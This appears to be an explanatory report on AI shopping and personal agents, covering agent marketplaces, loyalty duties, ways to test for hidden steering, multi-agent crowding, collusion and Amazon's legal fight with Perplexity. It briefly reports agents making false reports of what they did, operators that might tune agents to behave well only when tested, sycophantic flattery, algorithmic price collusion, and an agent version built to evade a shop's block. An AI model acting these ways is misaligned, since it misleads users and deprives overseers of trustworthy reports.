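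Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Only one version, an all-Opus market, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them. One man's agent had bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

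In the mixed markets, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. Across all four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to prices or the chance of a sale.

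People with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. With so few people, that split could be chance, though some of them may have noticed a difference. But they were comparing the results side by side, which ordinary shoppers can't do.

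The participants were colleagues who volunteered, and some had asked their agents to be nice. A market of strangers and companies would probably be harsher. Both models came from one developer and have since been replaced by newer ones. The agents also chose whom to deal with, so Opus may have got better results partly by finding better opportunities, which would still benefit its users.

Someone who pays for a better model gains partly at the expense of the other party. If the buyer and the seller both upgraded from Haiku to Opus, the two effects would nearly cancel out, and the price would change by about 23 cents. Each would have a good reason to pay for the upgrade, but neither would get a much better price. Muse's paid plans could create the same situation, because they include a more advanced model.

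### What a duty of loyalty would cover

Whitt and Consumer Reports want the companies that run personal agents to owe their users a duty of loyalty, as a solicitor owes a client. In English law, a person with such a duty must not secretly profit from their position. One firm helped investors buy a hotel in Monte Carlo and also took a €10 million commission from the seller without properly telling the investors. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court held that the commission belonged to them.

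In the Leeds booking, this rule would stop the operator from quietly taking £5.90 from one of the hotels. The operator could tell the user about the fee and get consent, or pass the money on. Disclosing the fee in the terms of service would achieve little, because hardly anyone reads them. It would be more useful to state beside the recommendation that this hotel pays a fee and the other doesn't, but reading that would take some of the attention the agent was supposed to save.

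An alternative is to remove the operator's reason to steer users. The operator could charge every seller the same fee, or keep information about fees away from the part of the system that ranks the options. Lawmakers could also ban commissions. Britain banned them at the end of 2012 for financial advisers who recommend investments, and many people with small savings now go without advice, partly because they would have to pay for it directly. A similar ban could end free agents, and the people least able to pay £15 a month would lose access first.

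The law is unclear on whether a platform agent already owes its user a duty of loyalty. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who arranged loans for their customers, and took commission from the lenders, owed those customers no such duty, because the dealers were plainly acting in their own interest as sellers. Meta could similarly argue that everyone knows it runs Muse to make money. A user could reply that Muse, unlike a dealer selling a car, is supposed to act for them. Legislation could settle the question before anyone sues.

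Loyalty in this sense mainly concerns conflicts of interest, so it wouldn't cover most of the failures in these experiments. Gemini wasn't earning commission for anyone when it recommended $336 flights to people who had asked for the cheapest, and an agent that gives a restaurant its user's passport number is careless rather than disloyal. Human agents also have duties to follow instructions and take reasonable care. A law for AI agents would need to include those duties too, or an operator with no commercial stake in a choice could let its agent choose badly.

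### How to check an agent's loyalty

Users can't do much of the checking themselves. Project Deal suggests that their satisfaction is a poor guide to how well an agent served them, and the false reports in Liu's cancellation tests show that an agent's own account can be wrong. A complete record of an agent's actions would help only if it also included the options the agent rejected and why it rejected them.

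A better method is to change one thing and see whether the choice changes. A tester could send the same request many times, with a hotel paying commission in half of the trials. If the agent chose that hotel more often in those trials, commission would be affecting the choice. The same method could test whether an email about a pension leads the agent to recommend more expensive flights. Liu's five conditions for success would add checks on privacy, spending limits and honesty.

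Detecting an effect as small as a rise from 50% to 55% in how often an agent picks a hotel takes about 1,600 trials of each kind. No ordinary user would run 3,200 searches to investigate a loss of £6, but a regulator or consumer group could automate the searches and stop each one before payment. The tester would need the operator to disclose which sellers pay it, and would have to repeat the test after each major update. A company might also recognise the tests and make its agent behave better during them, as Volkswagen did with software that cut its diesel cars' emissions when it detected an emissions test.

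The method works best when a request has a right answer, as Liu's did. A tester could show that commission influenced the choice between the two rooms in Leeds, but not which room a loyal agent should have picked.

### Gaps in English law

In December 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute published *The Regulation of Delegation*, which examines how well the law of England and Wales protects people who use advanced AI assistants. The law firm AWO wrote the legal analysis behind it. MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025) reports that the study concluded the law offers "no meaningful protection" against the harms such assistants can cause.

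AWO applied existing UK law to four hypothetical situations. Its analysis covered areas including data protection, consumer protection, contract and human rights, according to Wiggin's *Advanced AI Assistants*. In one situation, an assistant gradually reflects and reinforces a political stance until its user's views become more intolerant. Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms* reports significant legal gaps in all four, partly because Britain has no AI-specific legislation. Existing rules that might apply often fit badly and do little to protect people in practice.

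The political example shows why, because laws about false advertising or faulty goods apply when something definite has gone wrong, such as a lie or a broken product. An assistant that agreed with its user slightly too often for a year might never give a reply that anyone could complain about. Small biases in shopping raise a similar difficulty, though a court can at least establish that there was a hidden commission.

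Other lawyers and regulators are more confident in existing law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, expects the ordinary rules of contract and negligence to govern most harms from AI. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the taskforce considers English law flexible enough to deal with new problems. The British regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications agree that existing law applies to AI agents, according to Ashurst's *DRCF*.

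These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the taskforce addresses who is liable once somebody brings a claim, while the Ada Lovelace Institute asks whether people are protected in practice. A user who has lost £6 may have a good claim but never discover the loss, and proving the claim would cost thousands of pounds. Flexible law also develops through cases, and people rarely sue over losses this small.

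A regulator is therefore more likely than a court case to deal with steering. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first. It could probably treat an undisclosed commission as misleading. It would find it harder to act against a company whose agent recommends more expensive flights to people with pensions, because the company could truthfully say it never told the agent to do so.

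## What happens when many agents act at the same time

An agent that works only for its user can still serve that user badly if thousands of other agents, each working only for its own user, make the same choice at the same time. Roads jam and hotels fill when many people choose the same ones, so the best choice for one person often depends on what others choose.

### Two roads and 1,000 drivers

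Suppose 1,000 people drive into a town every morning. Road A always takes 30 minutes. Road B takes 10 minutes plus one more for every 40 cars on it. When empty, road B is much faster than road A, so an agent that ignores the other agents will send its user there. If every agent does this, all 1,000 cars take road B and each trip takes 35 minutes, while road A is empty.

Drivers who notice this will move to A until the two roads are equally fast, which happens with 800 cars on B, because 10 + 800/40 = 30. Everybody then takes 30 minutes, as they would without road B.

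Each car on B delays every other car there by 1.5 seconds. Drivers have little reason to care about that, but across 800 cars it adds up to 20 minutes. A driver who switches from B to A therefore loses no time and saves the others a total of 20 minutes. Moving more drivers to A keeps reducing the total travel time until only 400 are left on B. At that point, the next driver to move would lose ten minutes and save the others a total of ten. A system that could assign everyone would therefore send 400 people to B, where they take 20 minutes, and 600 to A, where they take 30. The average falls to 26 minutes.

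This system saves the town 67 hours every morning compared with drivers adjusting separately, and it makes nobody slower. But the 400 people on B get the entire gain. The other 600 could each save almost ten minutes by disobeying, and if enough of them did, the gain would disappear.

The system therefore needs a rule for who gets road B. Each driver could use it two days in five, for an average trip of 26 minutes. Or drivers on B could pay a charge worth ten minutes of their time, with the money shared among all 1,000. If everyone valued time equally, that would also leave each driver as well off as a 26-minute trip would. But a nurse who is late for a shift can't wait until Thursday for a turn, and rich drivers would find the charge easier to pay. A company running the system might prefer to reserve B for its subscribers. Somebody has to choose between these rules, and comparing average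 travel times won't show which is fair.

A single company is also unlikely to run every driver's agent. Suppose it runs 500, and the other 500 people choose for themselves. To give its own users the lowest average time, it should send 150 of them to B and 350 to A. The other 500 drivers will all take B because B is faster.

| Who decides | Cars on B | Minutes on B | Minutes on A | Average for the town |
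|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent picks B | 1,000 | 35 | – | 35 |
| Drivers adjust separately | 800 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| One system assigns all 1,000 | 400 | 20 | 30 | 26 |
| One system assigns 500, to help its own users | 650 | 26.25 | 30 | 27.6 |
| One system assigns 500, to help the whole town | 500 | 22.5 | 30 | 26.25 |

When the company plans routes to help its own users, they average 28.9 minutes and non-users take 26.25. Everyone on B has a shorter trip than before, but any one user would be better off leaving the company and driving on B. If the company tried to help the whole town, it would send all its users to the slow road. A duty of loyalty to each individual user would seem to forbid both plans, because B is always faster for that user. Lawmakers who want agents to coordinate would have to say whether an agent may ever put its users as a group, or the public, ahead of the person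 it represents.

### What navigation apps do to traffic

Navigation apps provide the best evidence from daily life, although drivers can ignore their advice. They seem to help the people who use them. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021) simulated pandemic-era traffic in Salt Lake City and estimated that Google Maps saved its users 6.5% of their travel time on average, or 12.5% when it changed their route.

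The benefits can shrink as more people follow the same advice. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) used GPS data to simulate the morning rush in Florence, Milan and Rome. They requested routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom, and raised the share of drivers following those routes from none to all. The other drivers took the fastest route, with some random error. In heavy traffic, when everyone followed an app, the number of road segments in use fell by 12–14% in Florence, 10–14% in Rome and 4–7% in Milan, depending on the app.

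Cornacchia and colleagues found that the effect of navigation apps on carbon dioxide emissions, which rise when cars crawl or keep stopping, depended on the city. In Rome, Google Maps cut emissions most when 40% of drivers followed it. When everyone followed it, emissions were 2.2% higher than with no app. With Bing Maps, they were 9.1% higher. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom cut emissions by 19–22% even when everyone followed them, probably because the apps sent drivers to large roads with room to spare, while Rome's large roads were already busy.

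Using a different app wouldn't have changed much. The apps' routes for the same trip overlapped by 76% on average, and a mixture of apps gave similar results. TomTom's fuel-saving routes followed the same pattern, because a route that saves fuel for one car may not do so once everyone takes it. However, the researchers requested routes based on typical traffic, so the simulated apps couldn't react to the jams they caused. Real apps can divert some drivers when a road fills up, so crowding is probably less severe in reality than in the simulation.

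Live traffic data can at best bring travel time in the invented town down to 30 minutes. Getting it to 26 requires some drivers to accept a slower road than they could have taken. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes Google's test of a mild version of this. For six months in ten large American cities, Google Maps alternated from day to day between its usual routes and routes that avoided about 100 congested stretches of road in each city. The alternatives it offered took about as long as the usual routes, and it changed fewer than 2% of trips.

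Speeds rose by about 2% on the stretches Google Maps avoided and by about 0.35% across all affected roads, including those that took the extra cars. A 0.35% increase saves about six seconds on a half-hour trip. The gain is small, but it required changing very few trips, and drivers who didn't use the app benefited too.

The alternative routes took about as long, so drivers in the trial gave up little by taking them. But Google chose which roads to relieve, and Arora and Kreidieh don't mention consulting drivers or the people who live beside the roads that got busier. By contrast, *Optimising Network Traffic Flow with Cooperative Traffic Management in the Amsterdam Region* (2020) describes a pilot in which public and private partners jointly set the goals and conditions for rerouting drivers.

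Larger gains would probably need real sacrifices. *Evaluation results of the Amsterdam, Netherlands, practical trial* cites theoretical savings of 10% to 30% of total travel time from advice that takes other drivers into account. The fall from 30 minutes to 26 is 13%, which is within that range. But Mariska van Essen's doctoral research, as reported by the University of Twente (2018), found that people only sometimes accept a detour for the common good, and less often in daily life than they say they would.

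Agents could bypass this reluctance. A driver can see a detour on the map and refuse it, but someone whose agent books the 7:40 train to relieve crowding on the 8:10 may never learn that the later train had seats. Coordination would then work better than it does with drivers, partly because people would know less about what they had given up.

### Fifty agents and one warning

Agents can crowd onto the same road without a central system directing them. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads each day. A road took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. When the agents heard each morning which road had been emptier the day before, their trips averaged 64 minutes.

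The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers were expected to see the same information and switch, which might congest the emptier road. The average trip rose to 95 minutes. About 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road, and many explained that they expected the others to move. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching, but hardly any did, even after 100 days.

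Groups of 20 people who got the same warning averaged 62 minutes. The people differed from each other much more than the agents did, with some nearly always taking the emptier road and others nearly always avoiding it. This variety may have kept the roads balanced, though the experiment didn't isolate its effect.

When 15 agents shared the roads with five people, the people learned to take the road the agents avoided. The people's trips averaged 44 minutes and the agents' trips 80. The overall average of 71 minutes was far better than with agents alone, but the agents bore nearly all the delay. If those agents had been driving people to work, the people who delegated would have travelled for over half an hour longer, on average, than those who chose for themselves.

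The experiment's instructions encouraged this kind of second-guessing by telling every agent to consider how others might react. The effect also varied by model. The warning added only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4 mini could reason before answering, it averaged 70 to 75 minutes with the warning. But agents using a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, crowded onto one road at the default reasoning setting even without the warning, so upgrading the model does not reliably solve the problem.

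Giving agents different information worked better than giving them all the same information. In groups of 20 agents that all received the previous day's travel times, the average trip took 71 minutes. When five of the 20 received the warning instead, the average fell to 65 minutes, because those five avoided the road that too many of the others were choosing.

A simpler experiment helps explain why copies of a model have trouble avoiding each other's choices. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models questions with many valid answers, such as naming a city. Copies of one model matched 72% of the time when trying to give the same answer as a partner, compared with 31% for people. When trying to give different answers, the copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with only 4% for people. Pairing different models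 reduced the matches, as did telling a model to write a long list of answers and pick one at random.

A better model can become a disadvantage once enough people have it. In *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026), 11 agents repeatedly chose between two sides. Each agent on the less crowded side gained a point, and every other agent lost one. A single Gemini 3.1 Pro agent among ten copies of a weaker model scored 0.11 points more per round than the copies did. When six of the 11 agents were Gemini 3.1 Pro, they scored 0.33 points less per round than the rest. Six agents are a majority of 11, so all six lost a point whenever they made the same choice.

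Chong and colleagues calculate the share of stronger agents at which their advantage should vanish. Suppose each weaker agent picks one side with probability ½ + ε, and each stronger agent detects this leaning and picks the other side with probability *q*. If the stronger agents make up a share *f* of the group, the two sides balance when 2ε(1 − *f*) = (2*q* − 1)*f*. With the values estimated from the experiment, ε = 0.039 and *q* = 0.737, that happens when *f* is about 14%. A more reliable model has a higher *q*, so its advantage vanishes at a lower share of users. The experiment had at most three runs of each kind, and the single agent's lead could be due to chance. The loss for the six is easier to trust because it follows from the fact that they are a majority and tend to act alike.

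Crowding does little harm when resources are plentiful. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, simulated seven agents competing for a shared resource such as charging points. Agents that learned from experience mostly did better when there was room for more than half of them. When there was room for fewer, the best agents were the simplest, which decided at random whether to try for a place, with a probability matched to the number of places. The learning agents used very small, old language models, but the comparison supports the case for some randomness. A booking agent could likewise choose at random among restaurants its user would like equally.

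### When buyers and sellers both send agents

Unlike the agents on those two roads, agents in a market can ask each other questions and make offers, which might match people with what they want more efficiently. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built to test this. Its larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with an agent. A customer might want a particular Mexican dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched, messaged restaurants, received offers and paid for one. A meal that met every requirement was worth twice its average price to the customer, and any other meal was worth nothing. The score was this value minus the price paid.

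When the market gave agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total score. When agents had to search for themselves, the leading models did worse, but they still beat a method that picked the cheapest restaurant serving the right dishes and ignored whether it had live music or outdoor seating. Talking to the restaurants' agents helped the models learn things the menus left out.

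Agents made worse choices when they were given longer lists of search results. When the number of results rose from three to 100, the total score fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found. This is evidence against the hope that agents will widen people's choices simply by searching further than a person would.

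The agents also accepted offers too quickly. Depending on the model and the type of business, they took the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never took the third. This doesn't hurt a customer if the offers are equally good. But if most customers' agents behave this way, a restaurant gains more from replying a second sooner than from cooking better food or charging less. A chain that replies automatically would win customers from a family restaurant with a slower system. The marketplace could probably reduce the problem by holding all offers for a minute and delivering them together in random order, though Bansal and colleagues didn't test this. Newer models have since replaced the ones they used, and the simulated agents couldn't learn from a bad meal.

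Failures like the crowded road and the rush for first offers happen because agents coordinate too little or too clumsily, but agents that coordinate well can also cause harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure: miscoordination, in which agents with compatible aims get in each other's way; conflict, in which agents' aims clash; and collusion, in which agents cooperate at someone else's expense. Making agents better at coordinating would reduce miscoordination but could make collusion worse. For example, models that match each other's answers 72% of the time without communicating might also settle on the same high price.

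Hadfield and Koh review evidence that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without being told to cooperate. Suppose two competing petrol stations each let a program set their prices. When one program cuts its price, the other soon follows, so the first wins few customers and earns less on each sale. Both programs learn to stop cutting, and the price stays high. Petrol prices in Germany seem to have followed this pattern after stations began using such software in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed, their profit margins rose only after both had adopted it.

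These programs belonged to sellers, and the buyers were people. Buyers' agents could make collusion harder by checking every station and sending drivers to whichever one cut its price. They could also make it easier if sellers' agents learned competitors' prices from them. Ballestero and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official, Daniel Glad, who said companies should ask whether their AI tools help them coordinate with competitors.

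### One fault, every user

Agents that depend on the same system also fail at the same time. Suppose ten million people have agents, and each agent breaks down one day in 100. If the agents run on separate systems, about 100,000 people lose theirs on any given day, and hotels and taxi firms can handle the extra phone calls. If all the agents depend on one system, all ten million people lose theirs on the same day and start phoning at once. The average number of breakdowns is the same, but the shared failure is much worse because everyone needs the same alternatives together. Some users may also be unable to log in to other services because their passwords are stored in the agent.

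In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and led airlines to cancel thousands of flights. A faulty update that leaves a system running can do more damage than an outage, because the system acts on the mistake, and less obvious faults take longer to notice. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it had made the chatbot too flattering. An agent with the same fault and the ability to spend money might have approved many bad purchases before the update was withdrawn.

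Security flaws spread in a similar way. A trick that misleads one agent will probably work on others that run the same model with the same instructions. Muse's separate virtual machines can help stop an intruder from moving from one user's data to another's, but they don't stop the same trick from working on each machine. However, a company that runs every agent can repair them all within hours. If ten million people looked after their own agents, many of the agents would go unrepaired for years.

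False information can affect even agents from different developers. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same trading situations. More capable models acted more alike, even after accounting for how each responded to the gap between price and true value. Whether two models came from the same developer made no clear difference to how alike they acted. In a simulated market, AI traders with accurate information kept the price closer to true value than traders who bought and sold at random did.

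Ross and colleagues then showed every AI trader comments claiming that the true value was 25–30% lower than the displayed figure, with instructions to trade on the lower one. When all the traders were AI, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as with only random traders. This was partly because the agents followed instructions, but the outcome would be similar if people's agents all believed the same false news report. After a false report that an airline was about to fail, millions of agents might cancel tickets on the same afternoon, and the refunds could cause the airline to fail.

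Companies often limit the damage from bad updates by releasing them to 1% of users first. This catches faults that affect each user separately, such as crashes, but it can miss harm that appears only when everyone has the update. With 500 cars on road B, moving ten drivers from A to B in a test would save each of them about seven minutes and look like a success. But giving everyone the same advice would put all 1,000 cars on B. Companies would therefore need to test how large groups of agents behave together, as well as how a few perform among users of the old version.

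### Bargaining as a group

If agents organised customers to act together, as Consumer Reports suggests, the power to move many people at once could benefit those people. A household that pays £35 a month for broadband has little bargaining power, because its provider would lose only £420 a year if the household left. A hundred thousand such households are worth £42 million a year. If their agents could move them all to whichever provider made the best offer, a provider might well agree to £28 a month, which would save each household £84 a year.

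Group deals have worked without AI. In 2018 the British energy regulator, Ofgem, had a switching service negotiate a tariff for 50,000 customers who had stayed on expensive default rates. About 22% of them switched, compared with less than 3% of similar customers who received no offer. Those who switched saved about £300 a year on average. Agents could get more people to switch by handling the paperwork.

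A group can bargain well only if it can leave its provider, so its members would have to authorise their agents in advance to switch under agreed conditions, such as a saving of at least £50 and no slower connection. The agents would also have to wait for better offers. Those in Magentic Marketplace would bargain badly because they usually took the first offer. A provider shouldn't be able to find out which households would have paid £35 anyway, or it could offer the discount only to the others. Members who need something unusual, such as a very reliable line for working at home, should be able to stay out of the deal.

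The operator would also need to act in the members' interest, rather than steer them to whichever provider pays it the largest fee. Meta also supplies service agents to businesses, so it could run the agents on both sides of the negotiation. People outside the group might lose out if providers raised their prices to pay for the group's discount. If older and poorer people are slower to adopt agents, as they were with ChatGPT, they would be more likely to pay those higher prices.

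Competition law mostly targets agreements between sellers, but it can also apply to buyers. European and British rules generally don't apply to people shopping for their own households, but they do cover businesses, including an agent's operator. If the operator openly negotiated one contract for its users, it would resemble a buying club, which the law usually allows. If Meta and OpenAI secretly agreed on the most their agents would pay for a hotel room, that would look much more like a cartel. Travellers might pay less at first, but hotels that earned too little might cut staff or close. American courts make a similar distinction. They usually accept joint buying that lowers costs but can treat secret price-fixing between competing buyers as illegal.

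Size matters too, because a group that makes up most of a seller's customers can force prices below what it costs to provide the service. In its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission considers joint buying unlikely to harm competition if the buyers together have no more than 15% of the market. That leaves plenty of room for household bargaining, since a group of 100,000 would be fewer than one in 200 British households.

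## Whether people can choose, change and leave their agent

A hundred thousand households can bargain with a broadband company because they can leave it. People have similar bargaining power with the company that runs their agent, so the company has less control over defaults where they can easily switch to another provider.

Suppose switching to a new agent takes three hours of granting permissions and explaining preferences, and the user values an hour at £15. Switching then costs £45. If the old agent's steering costs the user £2 a year, switching takes more than 22 years to pay for itself. If the user could transfer their history in ten minutes, switching would cost £2.50 and pay for itself in 15 months.

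In many markets, the few customers who are ready to leave protect the rest. A supermarket that raises the price of milk loses the shoppers who notice, which discourages it from overcharging those who don't. But a personal agent deals with each user separately, so its provider could treat users who seem likely to leave better than those who seem likely to stay. Making it easy to leave would then do less to protect people who never consider leaving.

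Switching agents also achieves little if the new agent can't use the shops its user likes. American courts have begun to decide whether a shop can keep agents out, in a case Amazon brought against Perplexity, the AI search company that makes the Comet browser.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, compare products and buy them. Amazon told Perplexity that agents had to identify themselves in its store and that Comet's agent wasn't allowed there. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, the complaint alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version designed to evade it within 24 hours. Amazon sued on 4 November. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*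 (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person.

Amazon said it was protecting its customers. In a letter to Perplexity four days before the lawsuit, Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords and payment details but disclaimed responsibility for keeping them safe. Amazon also complained that Comet didn't offer to add a product to an existing delivery, which can save time and a shipment. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, has said that rivals' agents don't tailor their choices well to the shopper and often show the wrong price or delivery date, according to Fortune (2025).

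Perplexity replied that passwords stay on the user's own device and that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads", according to Insurance Journal (2025). Both companies could be right, since an agent that ignores sponsored listings costs Amazon money whether or not it handles passwords safely.

The case depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law that forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted an injunction to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that she expected Amazon to win because it hadn't authorised the access, even if its customers had. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that she relied on an earlier case in which Facebook defeated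 Power Ventures, a company that kept using Facebook members' accounts with their consent after Facebook told it to stop.

Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. At a hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which it then uses to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he added, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia.

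On 4 August the court lifted the injunction and held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the reasoning. Comet runs on the user's computer. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the browser exchanges information with Amazon's servers, so Perplexity doesn't "access" them. The Assistant doesn't either, because the law applies to people and the Assistant is a tool.

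The court was also reluctant to stretch a criminal law, because treating Perplexity as a hacker might make its customers accomplices. It thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak, since the claim that the Assistant might miss the best product or price was rather abstract. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

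The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had urged the court to reject Amazon's reading of the law, called the decision "a win for user control", but the win was limited. The court found that Perplexity had never entered, so it didn't decide whether a customer's permission overrides a shop's refusal. It also considered only how likely Amazon was to succeed under the hacking law and a similar Californian one, leaving Amazon free to sue on other grounds, such as contract.

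In his comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman points out that, according to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. If the user is the one accessing the store, the user is also the one breaking those terms, and Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. Amazon would probably rather block the agent or close a few accounts than sue its own customers, but the threat of losing an account might be enough to deter someone with years of orders and a Prime subscription from using the agent.

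Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint eleven days later, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. The August ruling depended closely on how the Assistant works, so new facts about that could still change the outcome.

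### Muse and the machine in the cloud

Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before. Customers who sent it to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. Amazon had asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta had declined.

According to Constantin, Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' credentials and bypasses the personalised parts of its pages. Meta said at Muse's launch that the agent can use a password without seeing it, but it didn't respond to reporters' questions about the block. An Amazon spokesperson compared agents to food-delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. However, a delivery app sells the restaurant's meals through its own service, whereas Muse acts for someone who already has an Amazon account. Using Muse is more like sending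 a friend to the shop, although Muse shops for a great many people and belongs to another large company.

According to Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, Amazon fell back on its terms of use for two reasons. The hacking law no longer looked useful after the August ruling, and Muse gave no name that Amazon could list in robots.txt, the file where a website names the automated visitors it doesn't want. Amazon had used that file in November 2025 to stop ChatGPT's agents from reading its product pages, according to TechRadar's *Amazon blocks ChatGPT's new shopping agent*. An agent that identifies itself is therefore easier to block than one that doesn't, which gives developers a reason to disguise their agents unless shops promise to admit those that identify themselves.

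The August ruling may not help Meta if the two companies go to court. Comet's browser runs on the user's computer, but Muse's runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so Meta's computers contact Amazon's directly. The Ninth Circuit distinguished Perplexity from Power Ventures on this point, because Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. Cooley warns that agents that don't relay through the user's computer carry more legal risk. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the court left open the question of agents that have more autonomy or whose developers control them more closely. Muse keeps working after its user closes the app, which could count against Meta on both points.

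Meta could still draw on a case Goldman recalls, in which Cablevision kept its customers' video recordings on its own equipment. The court held that the customers had made the copies, because they pressed the button. Meta could similarly argue that each virtual machine in effect belongs to one user and goes where that user sends it. This argument would be more convincing when someone asks for a particular kettle than when Muse finds a recipe and suggests buying the ingredients.

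For users who want to stay in charge, where the browser runs is an odd basis for a legal distinction. The Assistant runs on the user's computer but takes its instructions from Perplexity's servers, so Perplexity could steer purchases much as Meta could. A small company might rent a cloud machine to run an agent that follows only its user's instructions, yet face more legal risk than Perplexity does. If other courts follow the Ninth Circuit, developers will probably move browsers onto users' devices, which may help privacy but won't make the agents more likely to act in users' interests.

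### Which shops let agents in

Retailers disagree about how much to allow AI shopping agents to do. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, contrasts Amazon's ban with the response of Shopify, which supplies software to online shops and welcomed Meta's Muse. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) describes several positions in between. Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse*, reports that eBay changed its policy in November.

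| Company | What it allowed in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shopify | Welcomed Muse |
| QVC | Lets agents complete purchases |
| Walmart | Lets people pick its products in Google's Gemini, then has its own agent, Sparky, take over the basket |
| Tapestry, which owns the handbag brand Coach | Sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents out of its own checkout |
| eBay | Bans agents that place orders without human review, and has started blocking some from browsing |
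| Amazon | Blocks outside agents while building its own |

Amazon's refusal matters most because Amazon is so large. PYMNTS reports that about 61 million American consumers start their shopping research with AI, but 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases were still completed on Amazon's website. People whose agent can't access Amazon can complete the purchase themselves, as most people still do, but the agent can't check Amazon's current price for them. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, so switching from Muse to one of those wouldn't solve the problem.

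The eBay block affected someone who wasn't using an agent to buy anything. Apetrei, citing a report in The Verge, describes a reader who had Muse compile a daily digest of watches for sale, with prices, shipping details and notes on condition. After several weeks, Muse could no longer retrieve the listings. When The Verge tried other searches, Muse sometimes directed users to outside sites that mirrored eBay's listings. A block can therefore send shoppers to copies of a shop, where the prices may be out of date and nobody has checked the sellers. By 12 November access was inconsistent, and eBay declined to say whether it had recently added new limits.

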